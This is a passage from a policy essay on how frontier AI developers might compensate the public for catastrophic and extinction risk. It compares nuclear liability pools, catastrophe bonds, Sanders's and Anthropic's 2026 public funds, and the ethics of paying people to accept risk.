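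Trout has several reasons for the cap. A company already can't pay more than it owns, so a cap set well above that, with compulsory insurance, makes more money available than unlimited liability without insurance. Premiums for unlimited cover would be prohibitively expensive. He also thinks a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

When developers do less, the people exposed face less risk. Weil wants strict liability because it makes a company consider whether to build a system at all, and a cap weakens that incentive for the most dangerous systems. At $10 million a life, a $200 billion cap covers 20,000 deaths, so a developer deciding whether to train a model would have no financial reason to consider any deaths beyond that number. Trout answers that AI also brings benefits its developers can't charge for, so premiums should stay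 affordable. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about inventors, but it still leaves the people at risk unpaid.

His better argument is that nuclear insurers help prevent accidents. Competing insurers rarely pay for safety research, because their rivals would benefit too. Nuclear insurers avoid this problem by pooling their money, and their engineers inspect plants regularly. Damage to the plants themselves is covered by a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs its own inspections. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and to the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

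A similar pool could make AI companies safer. But an insurer would never have to pay claims for human extinction, so it would look hardest for failures that lead to claims. Precautions against those failures might also reduce the risk of extinction, though the insurer would have no financial reason to check whether they did.

### Making rivals pay

In the nuclear scheme, payments from the other reactor owners make up more than nine-tenths of the guaranteed money. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes the same idea for AI. If a developer couldn't pay for all the damage from a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier developers would cover the rest. Each one's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

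Friedman hopes developers would then watch each other. At present, a company that slows down to be careful may fall behind one that doesn't. If it had to help pay for its rival's disaster, it would have a reason to demand audits, share safety tools and agree on minimum standards. He would exempt such agreements from competition law.

A company may take more risks if others pay for the damage. Friedman's main safeguard is to spend everything the responsible company has before anyone else pays. The one drawback he sees is that bankruptcy might destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough or pass its technology to less scrupulous owners. The law could instead set a fixed sum above which others pay, and treat their payments as loans to the responsible company.

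His formula for risk is less convincing. He says a safer company would owe less, but the formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure a company's size. Two developers of the same size would pay the same share even if one ignored every warning, much as reactor owners paid the same indemnity fee whether or not they ran their plants well.

The group would also be small. The nuclear pool can raise $15.8 billion from 95 reactors, at $166 million each including a surcharge. Five AI developers would each have to promise about $3.2 billion to match that. They could probably do so, since Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement out of its own funds. But Friedman compares AI catastrophes with the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Even $200 billion from each developer would cover only a sixteenth of that.

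A catastrophe could also make the whole group poorer just when it had to pay. After Fukushima, Japan shut down its other reactors, and their owners lost income. A government might similarly shut down AI systems after a disaster, and investors would probably pull out of the companies even if it didn't.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, would classify frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for any harm that kills 100 people, seriously injures 500, does more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. If several developers contributed to one AI model, for example because one company adapted another's, victims could collect the whole sum from any of them, and the developers would settle their shares afterwards. The bill has no pool,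 liability cap or duty to insure, so victims would have an unlimited claim but no assurance that anyone could pay it.

It borrows part of exclusive liability by exempting businesses that only use a model or build products on it. It would also void contracts in which those businesses agree to cover a developer's liability. But victims could still sue those businesses under other laws, so insurers would have to keep covering everyone.

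### Government money and investors' money

Some proposals include government backing for AI insurance. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would combine compulsory private insurance, a shared industry pool and federal reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* suggests a scheme modeled on Price-Anderson for AI in fields such as health care and self-driving cars, where the harms are mostly smaller. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that a government that agrees in advance to cover the worst losses can ask for something in return, such as security measures, disclosure or contributions to a public fund. It adds that the American government has earned a modest profit from the nuclear scheme.

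The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants a federal backstop mainly so that businesses will keep adopting AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. OpenAI can reportedly buy only about $300 million of coverage, less than the amount required for a single nuclear site. A fault in one widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop for such losses and phase it in. It also recommends a national database of AI incidents, on which it says its other recommendations depend.

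A federal backstop changes who would pay the people harmed by a catastrophe, and those who pay taxes might fund part of their own compensation. Backstops also make dangerous projects cheaper to run, which is why their supporters want them. Unless the government charges for the coverage according to the risk, a backstop could put people in more danger than they faced before.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. In their article for AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil (the same Gabriel Weil who proposed punitive damages) describe how they would work:

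1. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells the bonds and keeps the investors' money in safe assets.
2. Each year the developer pays the investors a return. Reti and Weil guess that a disaster would cost investors an average of 2 percent of their money a year, and that they would want 10 to 14 percent in return for bearing a risk nobody understands well.
3. If a specified disaster happens, the entity releases the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back.

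The bond money is already set aside when a disaster happens, so it can be paid out even if the developer is bankrupt. But the sums are small. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise between $350 million and $500 million. At $10 million a life, $500 million covers 50 deaths. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, still below the nuclear cap.

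They add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was worse than developers had assumed. The price would reflect the risk of disasters that investors would survive, but it would leave out the risk of extinction, as a lender's interest rate would.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, Lawfare, September 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers that would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. The paper argues that courts are too slow for the job, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement between lawyers, without any expert investigation of what went wrong. All three authors come from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of the first specialist AI insurers, so they have a business interest in the idea.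 The proposal makes more sense as a way to share safety knowledge than as a way to raise money, because the developers' own capital would still be the main backing for any promise to pay.

### Which company caused it

A reactor accident happens in one place, and its operator is known. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI. Critics object that nuclear weapons are centrally controlled and cause distinct catastrophic events, while neither may be true of AI. In response, the paper says it is comparing AI with power stations. This answers the objection about weapons, but a power station accident is also a distinct event, and an AI disaster may not be.

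Suppose a terrorist starts a pandemic after getting part of the method from each of three companies' models and the rest from a textbook. Under strict liability, a court wouldn't have to find fault, but it would still have to decide whether any of the models caused the pandemic. The Future of Life Institute's rule for several developers covers companies that contributed to the same model, but it doesn't clearly cover companies whose separate models contributed to the same crime.

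A pool makes it easier to prove what caused the harm. If every developer pays when AI causes a catastrophe, a court needs to find only that AI caused it, and can leave the companies to argue about their shares. Reti and Weil describe a bond that would work in a similar way, paying out when total losses from AI across the industry pass a set figure. They acknowledge the drawback that a careless company loses little more than a careful one. Victims still could not collect until someone had decided what counts as an AI disaster, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes about that too.

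### Pricing disasters that have not happened

When nuclear insurance began, insurers had no record of reactor disasters either. They relied on engineers who could work out how a reactor might fail, and Trout expects AI insurers to do the same. But reactors are easier to assess, because a reactor runs for decades on much the same design and an inspector's knowledge stays useful. A frontier model may be out of date within months, and its own developers can't fully explain how it works.

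Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the government have insurers estimate their losses from AI disasters, as it already does for terrorism. Each year the US Treasury invents an attack in detail and requires most insurers in the market to estimate what they would lose. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider. The program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters could be much larger than a terrorist attack and could set off one another.

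A similar exercise for AI would help governments prepare and show how far a proposed liability cap falls short. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants that released a large amount of radiation caused more than $240 billion in total losses, about fifteen times the American cap for one accident. But the insurers estimate only the cost of an attack that the Treasury tells them to assume, not how likely it is. The cost of extinction is easy to state but its probability is disputed, so the exercise wouldn't narrow the 0.38 to 33 percent range of estimates.

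### Losses that leave no payer

Trout limits his nuclear model to insurable disasters and leaves extinction to his indemnity fees. *Duke Power* doesn't support applying the model to extinction either, because the Court relied on an assured fund and on Congress's promise to act after an accident.

A pool could still cover part of the compensation, and if advance payment covers only the harm that no guarantee covers, a larger pool means a smaller payment. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI causes a pandemic that kills two million people. At $10 million a life, the average person's share of that risk comes to $25. A pool that could pay every family in full would remove the need for that payment, while one with the nuclear cap would reduce it by about two cents. A separate 1 percent chance of extinction would add $100,000 to the average person's share, and no pool of any size would reduce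 that amount.

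## Who would pay, and from what money

No liability pool can cover extinction, so any payment for that risk has to come from money that someone has now. Frontier developers are the obvious payers. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it is now possible to compare one developer's finances with the cost of the payments.

### The bill for Americans and one company's revenue

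At $10 million a life, paying all 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 billion for a one in a million risk, $340 billion for a 1 in 10,000 risk, and $34 trillion for a 1 percent risk. That last sum is more than the country produces in a year.

Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35.3 billion. It took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The remaining $2.1 billion or so came in the last quarter of 2025. That is the difference between revenue of about $4.6 billion for all of 2025, from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and $2.5 billion for its first nine months, from Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).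 The table shows the largest risk to Americans that each of the company's resources would cover.

| Resource | Amount | Largest risk it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit, at the rate of the first half of 2026 | $3.2 billion a year | 1 in 1,050,000 |
| Revenue, twelve months to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | 1 in 96,000 |
| Revenue, at the rate of the third quarter | $67.8 billion a year | 1 in 50,000 |
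| Cash and short-term investments | $131.8 billion | 1 in 26,000 |
| The whole company, at the first day's closing price | about $1.75 trillion | 1 in 1,900 |

At the latest rate, a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 would use up all of Anthropic's revenue. The company couldn't spend that much, because computing took 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year. The profit in the top row leaves out some costs. With those included, the company made an operating loss of $693 million over the same six months. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, which is a poor guide to what the company can afford because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge caused by the company's rise in value.

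If the superforecasters' risk estimate is spread evenly to 2100, paying Americans for that risk would cost about $168 billion a year. Five companies of Anthropic's size could cover this with half their revenue. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, paying Americans would take all of it. Paying the whole world for the same risk would cost about $1.5 trillion a year, even at the lower world average VSL, which is more than four times the five companies' combined revenue.

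Developers are growing fast, and a tenfold rise in revenue would let each cover ten times the risk. That would raise the risk Anthropic could cover from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000, which is still far below 1 percent.

A company could also raise the money by selling shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering, the largest on record. Paying Americans for a 1 in 10,000 risk would take about four offerings of that size, and a 1 percent risk would take more than 400. The bottom row of the table is optimistic because nobody could sell a whole company at the price a small part of it sold for on one day.

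### Where the goods would come from

Money gives people a claim on goods and services that somebody has to produce. Americans consume about $19 trillion a year. If each of them received $100,000 and tried to spend it within a year, they would try to buy nearly three times as much as usual. Prices would rise until the money bought only what the economy could supply, and the average person would be no better off. Spreading the spending over forty years would reduce it to about 4.5 percent of consumption a year, but somebody would still have to consume less unless the economy grew to supply the extra goods.

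Customers might bear much of the cost through higher prices. Suppose developers owe every American $500 a year, roughly the payment implied by the superforecasters' estimate, and recover four-fifths of it by raising their prices. If everyone uses AI equally, directly or through the goods that other businesses make with it, each person receives $500 but pays $400 more for what she buys. Her net compensation is the remaining $100, which comes from the developers' owners.

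How much of the charge developers can pass on depends on how easily their customers could do without AI or buy it elsewhere. If a government charges only one company, rivals can undercut it, so the company's owners bear most of the cost. If a government charges all of them, prices are likely to rise. A retired man who never uses AI would then keep nearly all of his $500, while a heavy user might pay more in higher prices than she received. That seems fair enough, since he is exposed to the danger without getting the benefit of the product.

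The same problem would be more obvious if a government paid everyone out of general taxes, because the average taxpayer would be funding her own payment.

A better source might be the industry's spending on computing infrastructure. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Paying the $69.8 billion to Americans instead would give each of them about $205. The builders and electricians who would have built data centers could in time make things that people consume, and the company would have less computing power to train dangerous models. It would also have less to sell the following year, so it could not make the same payment for long.

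### The public funds on offer in 2026

In 2026, politicians and AI companies proposed several ways to share AI's wealth with the public. Some of the sums are comparable to the price of exposure, but the people proposing them gave reasons other than compensation for risk.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest of these proposals on June 18. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in their own stock. The stock would go into a public fund, which would give the Treasury 5 percent of its market value each year for direct payments and needs such as health care and housing. According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

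Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million people. That is almost exactly the price of a 1 in 10,000 risk, and about twice what Americans would be owed each year on the superforecasters' estimate. The match is a coincidence. If developers made their models completely safe, nothing would be owed for risk, but investors might well pay more for the shares, which would raise the dividend.

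Sanders himself defends the fund as a way for the public to share in AI's gains. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he says that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth", the resource being the collective knowledge that went into the models. He also treats extinction as a serious danger, but he deals with it in a separate bill, introduced in September with Representative Greg Casar. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, that bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and temporarily halt work on some advanced models. It remains in committee.

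Roll Call (2026) judged the fund bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no official cosponsors in June. The idea of public ownership has wider support than the bill. Fortune also reported that President Trump had proposed a government stake of unspecified size in AI companies, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts.

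Anthropic announced its own fund on October 18. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to the fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. If the baseline were the present value and the board agreed, a 50 percent rise would leave the fund with 7 percent of a company worth 1.5 times as much, slightly more than doubling the fund's value.

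Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price, 5 percent of the company is worth $64 billion, or $88 billion if one counts shares that it has promised but not yet issued. The larger amount would fund a one-time payment of about $260 to each American, enough to pay for a single exposure to a 1 in 39,000 risk, or $11 to each person in the world.

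The fund's stated purpose is the public good, such as helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". Nobody has a right to this money. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline, who would be eligible, when payments would start, or whether the fund's stake has a ceiling. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* quotes Elon Musk's suggestion of "giving the shares directly to the public", which would at least give people something they could sell.

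Together with the fund, pledges by the founders and employees bring the share of the company set aside for public purposes to roughly 20 percent, according to The New Indian Express. That share would be worth at most about $350 billion, the cost of Sanders's dividend for one year.

Anthropic discusses catastrophe more directly in its warnings to investors than in its plans for the fund. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that the company's registration statement says "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down. A group of advocacy organizations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm.

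Dario Amodei has also suggested a basic income, which the government could fund by taxing "relevant companies" or by raising the capital gains tax. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that Amodei would want this if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. Anthropic's proposals include different responses for unemployment of 5 percent, 10 percent, and an "unprecedented" level, and only the last includes a basic income. People who kept their jobs would therefore receive no basic income, even if a developer exposed everyone to a large risk for years. For catastrophic harms, the proposals would let the government block a model's release.

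OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth. Wilkins quotes the plan in *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The plan leaves policymakers and companies to work out where the initial money would come from. At a payout of 5 percent a year, the fund would need about $3.4 trillion to match the superforecasters' price for Americans. Wilkins objects to relying on the gains at all, because people need health care and housing that don't depend on the stock market.

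The investment firm Bridgewater's idea of a token tax would charge companies according to use, since tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At 10 percent of revenue, Anthropic would pay $6.8 billion a year at its latest pace, or $20 for each American, enough to pay them for a risk of two in a million. Customers would probably pay much of that. The tax would also be a crude charge for the risk of catastrophe, because use is a bad measure of danger. A harmless translation service can use billions of tokens while a company tests a dangerous model on a few. A token tax could help to pay for lost jobs, where heavier use is at least some sign of more disruption.

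### Payment in shares

Shares lose all their value in an extinction, so they are payment in advance only if people can sell them first. A fund that keeps the shares pays people more slowly. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 for each American. If its value stayed the same and AI killed everyone after ten years, each person would have received about $10,300 in dividends, and the $20,600 still in the fund would be lost. Public funds may also have trouble turning shares into cash. Anthropic said in its filing that it expects to pay no dividend "in the foreseeable future", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. If other companies did the same, Sanders's fund would have to sell $350 billion of stock every year to pay its dividends, and the selling could push the price down.

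Disasters that leave survivors give a better reason to prefer cash. An AI-assisted pandemic might lead governments to shut down AI systems, and developers' shares would crash just as bereaved families needed the money. If the chance of this is 1 percent, the shares would lose 90 percent of their value, and a dollar would be five times as useful to a survivor as it is today, then $1,045 in shares is as good as $1,000 in cash. A regulator could cover this modest difference by adding 4.5 percent to payments made in shares.

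Owning shares may also change what people want. If a pause in development cut the value of Sanders's fund by a third, each American would lose about $6,900, which gives everyone a reason to oppose the pause. The pause would still be worth it to someone who values her life at $10 million if it lowered her risk of death by more than 0.07 percentage points. People who distrust the estimates of danger might consider only the $6,900 loss. Sanders would give the fund's commissioners votes in each company so that they could block harmful decisions, but they would also have a duty to keep the fund solvent.

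### Splitting the bill among companies

Companies that owe money for the risk they create ought to pay in proportion to it. Suppose three developers owe $20 billion between them:

| Developer | Revenue | Share of the risk | Pays, if the split follows revenue | Pays, if the split follows risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | 10% | $12 billion | $2 billion |
| B | $30 billion | 30% | $6 billion | $6 billion |
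| C | $10 billion | 60% | $2 billion | $12 billion |

If the companies split the bill by revenue, the safest one pays most of the bill for the most dangerous one, C, which can carry on as before. If they split it by risk, C owes more than it earns and has to stop, and the total falls to $8 billion because most of the danger has gone. Splitting by risk is clearly better, but it requires an estimate of each company's risk, while splitting by revenue requires only their accounts.

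Sanders's tax would take a half share of every company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A maker of warehouse robots above that threshold would give up as large a share as a frontier AI developer. A laboratory with nothing to sell would owe nothing, even if it were trying to build superintelligence. Anthropic would have owed nothing in 2023, when its revenue was $41 million, although it was already training large models.

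The case for taxing suppliers is stronger than it may seem. Much of a developer's revenue goes to the companies that provide its chips and data centers, and some of those companies also own part of the developer. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at its offering price. A charge on developers alone would reach these companies only if it made developers buy less computing power from them.

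### Recipients and rivals abroad

Sanders's dividend and OpenAI's fund would go to Americans, a small minority of the people exposed. Only Anthropic's proposal leaves open the possibility of paying people elsewhere. Limiting payments to Americans fits poorly with Sanders's own argument to the Senate, reported by Thomson Reuters, that since AI rests on humanity's knowledge, "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity". Sharing his $350 billion a year among 8 billion people would give each about $44 a year. At the world average VSL, that would compensate them for a risk of death of about 1 in 86,000.

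If developers raised their prices to cover the tax, customers in Nairobi or Lima would help fund a dividend for Americans, even though those customers face the same danger from the same companies.

Other governments could charge the companies directly and pay their own citizens, but a small country has little to bargain with. If a country of 10 million people buys $100 million of AI services a year and the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, its citizens are owed $376 million a year at the world average VSL. A company billed that much would stop selling there, and the citizens would lose the product and still face the risk. The European Union or India could ask for more, because the companies would lose more by leaving.

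Critics of Sanders's bill told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies offshore and put American ones at a disadvantage. Under the bill, a company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same, but this rule would not cover a company that had always been foreign. If customers moved to such a company, the American fund would shrink, but Americans would face much the same risk, or more if the new supplier was less careful. The ban bill at least calls for agreements with other countries, and a charge would need them too.

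An agreement between countries would have to settle who owes whom. Suppose American developers together add a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death for everyone on Earth, and Chinese developers add the same. At $10 million a life, each country's developers would owe $100 a year to every person they put at risk. American companies would owe $140 billion a year to the 1.4 billion people in China, and Chinese companies would owe $34 billion a year to Americans. Congress seems very unlikely to send China the difference of $106 billion a year. It would be easier for each government to charge its own companies and pay its own citizens. Each American and each Chinese citizen would then receive $100 a year for a risk worth $200, and the more than 6 billion people who live in neither country would receive nothing.

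## Payment, poverty and free choice

Most people outside the United States and China have much lower incomes than Americans, so a payment that an American would hardly notice could be a large sum to them. Ethicists have long worried, mostly about medical research such as paid drug trials, that offering poor people money to take risks might coerce them, distort their judgment or exploit them. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

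### Coercion, undue inducement and exploitation

Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Payment in challenge studies*, apply the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's two-part test for coercion to research. A proposal is coercive if it would leave a person worse off than she would otherwise be and she has no reasonable alternative to complying. Someone who turns down an offer of money is no worse off than before. So Wertheimer and Miller (2008), in *Payment for research participation*, conclude that paying volunteers never coerces them, though it may sometimes be an undue inducement.

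According to Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel sets three conditions for undue inducement: someone offers a highly attractive good, the offer undermines the recipient's judgment, and the recipient agrees to serious risks that threaten her fundamental interests. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch explain in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?* that it depends on how fairly a deal divides the benefits and burdens. A person can be exploited even by a deal she understands, agrees to and gains from.

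Suppose a drug company runs the clinic in a poor village and wants a woman there to join a trial. The clinic is legally required to treat her son. If the company threatens to stop his treatment unless she joins, it coerces her, even if the trial is safe, the pay is generous and she understands everything.

Now suppose the company makes no threat but offers her $500,000 to take a drug with a 1 in 50 chance of killing her. That is more than the $282,000 that HHS's central VSL implies, so the price isn't unfairly low. But the company has unduly induced her, because she is so excited by the money that she ignores what her death would do to her children, who have nobody else.

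Finally, suppose the drug is safe and she reads the consent form carefully. The company knows she has no other work, so it pays her $20 for a month on a ward. It pays volunteers in a rich city $6,000 for the same month. She is $20 better off, but the company has exploited her.

Lower pay might prevent the undue inducement, but it would make the exploitation worse. In *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement*, Emanuel (2004) argues that properly approved research can't unduly induce anyone, because an ethics board has already ruled out substantial risks of serious harm. Largent and colleagues add that the board must judge the risk without counting the payment as a benefit. If a trial's risks are reasonable without payment, they are still reasonable when it pays $10,000. No competent board would have approved the 1 in 50 chance of death.

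### What money does to people's judgment

Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, tested these worries on patients deciding whether to join one of two real trials. One compared ways to quit smoking, and the other tried to get hospital patients to walk more. The researchers randomly offered each patient either no payment or one of two sums.

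| Trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking (654 patients) | 21.8% joined | 35.9% joined for $200 | 47.1% joined for $500 |
| Walking (642 patients) | 45.4% joined | 48.1% joined for $100 | 43.0% joined for $300 |

Payment more than doubled enrollment in the smoking trial but had no significant effect in the other. To look for undue inducement, Halpern and colleagues asked patients to rate the trial's risk on a ten-point scale. If payment made people disregard risk, those ratings should have mattered less to patients' decisions when the offer was larger. Neither trial showed this. Larger offers also didn't raise enrollment more among poor patients than rich ones, or lead patients to spend less time reading about the risks.

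*Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* (Benson, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, found that payment was associated with a smaller gap in enrollment between Black and White patients. That suggests money can remove obstacles to taking part. But both trials were fairly safe and nobody was offered more than $500, so we can infer little from the results about how people would respond to $100,000 for a 1 percent chance of death.

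The economist Sandro Ambuehl studied how offers of payment affect what people choose to learn. According to Econlife, he offered 671 people between $3 and $30 to eat insects that looked repulsive but were harmless. Some could first choose between a video on why eating insects is good and one on why it is bad. Those offered more money chose the encouraging video more often.

That can be sensible, even though it looks like self-deception. Suppose a woman doesn't know whether eating a cricket will be as bad as losing $2 or $40. If the offer is $30, she loses $28 by wrongly refusing and only $10 by wrongly accepting, so she has more reason to watch a video that might talk her into it. If the offer is $3, she loses $1 by wrongly refusing and $37 by wrongly accepting, so a video that might talk her out of it is more useful.

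Ambuehl proved a general version of this point, and *Does high pay equal "undue inducement"?* (2024) reproduces his conclusions. In his two experiments, the second with 406 people, a substantial minority made bad decisions, but higher offers didn't worsen those decisions in a way that would justify allowing a transaction but capping the pay. He recommends similar field experiments because eating a cricket is a poor model for selling one's eggs or carrying someone else's child.

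Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, accept that money doesn't seem to distort how people see risks, but still want a cap on payments. They worry about someone who strongly doesn't want to take part, perhaps because she distrusts the researchers, but joins because she can't afford to refuse. They think such a choice isn't really hers, however safe the trial. Until there is better evidence, they suggest a limit of about €100.

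Their limit covers only incentives, which are meant to persuade people to join a trial. They treat compensation for the burdens of a trial separately, as something researchers owe participants. A payment owed for exposure to AI risk is closer to compensation, so their limit would not apply to it, but it would apply to any extra money a developer offered to win people's agreement.

### Paying volunteers to catch a disease

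The debate about paying for risk itself is sharpest over challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test vaccines. Many guidelines warn against paying for the risk, and some call it unethical. In figures presented by Wertheimer, 94.5 percent of research ethics professionals in the United States thought it acceptable to compensate healthy volunteers for time, effort and inconvenience, but only 36.4 percent thought it acceptable to compensate them for risk.

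Grimwade and colleagues surveyed 264 members of the British public and 36 challenge trial experts. They described trials with risks of death or serious side effects from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, and asked how much volunteers should be paid. The public wanted pay to rise with risk and to average about three times the minimum wage. Only 1.1 percent of the public thought risk should not affect pay, compared with 37.1 percent of the experts.

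About 92 percent of the public, but only 28 percent of the experts, agreed that volunteers should receive money for the risk (ex ante compensation) and extra compensation if they were harmed (ex post compensation). About 72 percent of the public also agreed that large payments could impair a volunteer's judgment, yet most still supported paying for risk.

Actual payments followed no clear rule. In the 25 trials that experts described, volunteers received between nothing and £3,393. Two trials of the same pathogen, both in low- or middle-income countries, paid £15.36 and £38.50 a day. Grimwade and colleagues propose paying an hourly wage plus a sum for the risk, based on either the value of a statistical life or the extra pay in dangerous jobs.

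They argue that underpaying volunteers exploits them, and that this is a greater danger than undue inducement. *Avoiding exploitation in phase i clinical trials* (2018) similarly calls it misguided to protect volunteers by cutting their pay. Al and colleagues object that healthy volunteers are already mostly poor, and that higher pay might attract more poor people before it attracted any rich ones. That is a drawback if the burden of research ought to fall evenly. Paying people for extinction risk doesn't have this drawback, because everyone bears the risk whether or not they are paid.

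### The Swiss waste survey

Offers of money can also put people off. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents of central Switzerland whether they would accept a radioactive waste store in their community. The village of Wolfenschiessen was a candidate site. Of those interviewed, 50.8 percent said yes. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident a yearly sum, which ranged from about $2,000 to $6,500. Support fell to 24.6 percent.

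Researchers raised the offer for those who refused, up to $8,700 for some, and only one person changed his mind. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that in a second survey of 206 people, support fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought the money had crowded out civic duty. Residents who could have seen the nuclear waste store as their share of a national burden were instead being asked to sell something, and many didn't want to sell. A large payment might also have made the store sound more dangerous, but few residents said so when the economists asked them. If people had been holding out for more money, the higher offers should have won some of them over.

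The survey's main weakness is that nobody received any money. The economists also asked the same people twice in one interview, so a resident who had just said yes out of duty may have felt that accepting payment would make her look greedy. When the developer later offered Wolfenschiessen real yearly payments, its voters accepted the project. Voters in the canton as a whole, most of whom lived outside Wolfenschiessen, blocked it in 1995 and again in 2002.

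Other evidence is mixed. In a large randomized experiment in Germany, offering residents personal payments reduced support for new power lines, while payments to their communities made no difference. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that yearly payments didn't significantly reduce opposition. Opposition depended instead on how serious people thought the risk was for future generations and whether they trusted the Department of Energy. But a 1980 survey in rural Wisconsin, described in *Incentatives and Siting Process for RW facilities*, suggested that incentives could increase support.

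### Towns that said yes

Several towns have agreed to host nuclear waste in return for money:

| Town | Money on offer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfenschiessen, Switzerland | Yearly payments to the community | Town voted yes, canton voted no |
| Gyeongju, South Korea | 300 billion won in special aid | 89.5% voted yes in 2005 |
| Östhammar, Sweden | A share of up to 2 billion kronor | Council voted yes in 2020 |
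| Ignace, Canada | About C$170 million over 80 years | About 77% voted yes in 2024 |

In South Korea, four cities voted on the same day on hosting a nuclear waste site, and the one with the highest support won the site and the aid. This gave each city a reason to play down the danger. Sweden's nuclear industry instead promised money to both Östhammar and a rival town, Oskarshamn, with about three-quarters to go to whichever town was not chosen. A town that wanted only the money would have hoped to lose, so the payment was hardly a bribe to accept the waste.

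Gyeongju and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, so many residents knew the industry or worked in it, and their votes are weak evidence about places that had never hosted a reactor. All four places could also refuse, and the Wisconsin work lists some local control and a guarantee of public health and safety among the likely conditions for incentives to work. People exposed to AI risk have neither that control nor that guarantee. The Swiss case also shows what can go wrong when only some of the affected people are paid. A country that hosts a frontier developer may gain enough to welcome the risk, but other countries share the danger and, unlike the canton, have no vote.

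### The same risk at two prices

The VSL rises with income, so a payment based on it gives poorer people less for the same danger. Economists often estimate the VSL in one country from the VSL in another:
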